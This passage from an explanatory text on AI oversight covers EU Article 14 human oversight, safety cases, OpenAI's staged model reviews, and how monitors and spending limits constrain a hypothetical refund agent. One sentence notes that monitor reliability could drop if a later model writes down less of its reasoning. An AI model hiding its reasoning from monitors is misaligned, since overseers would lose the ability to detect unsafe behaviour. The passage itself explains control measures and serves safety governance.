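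Much of Article 14 concerns what people can do rather than how accurately they can predict the system. A stop button, for example, doesn't require a law of agent behaviour. But people can hardly understand an agent's capacities and limitations without some idea of which tasks it will fail, and they also need to know when to overrule it. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews described earlier, people who worked with AI did worse than they would have done by always accepting its answer, so people who can overrule a system can use that power badly.

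Some AI companies now use safety cases, which require more prediction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. A safety case for the refund agent might include the claims that it can't pay more than £50 at a time, that a monitor catches most wrong payments, and that the remaining losses are small enough to accept. Each claim needs evidence, and a critic can challenge any of them.

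OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It reviews each model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. It trains its frontier models without live internet access, and relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

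That change makes predictions more important just as the agent gets more tools. While a model has no internet access, OpenAI mainly needs to know that the isolation works. Once the model can act on a customer's computer, OpenAI also needs evidence about what it will do there. OpenAI evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, but that reliability could also change if a later model writes down less of its reasoning.

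A safety case applies only to the context it describes. If the company with the refund agent adds a tool for closing accounts, the £50 limit no longer caps the harm the agent can do, and the company has to revise its safety case. How much it has to redo depends on which regularities still hold with the new tool. If it has shown that the monitor works about equally well across many kinds of tools, it may only need to test the monitor briefly on the new one. But if all its evidence comes from refunds, it must test the monitor on account closures before giving the agent the tool.
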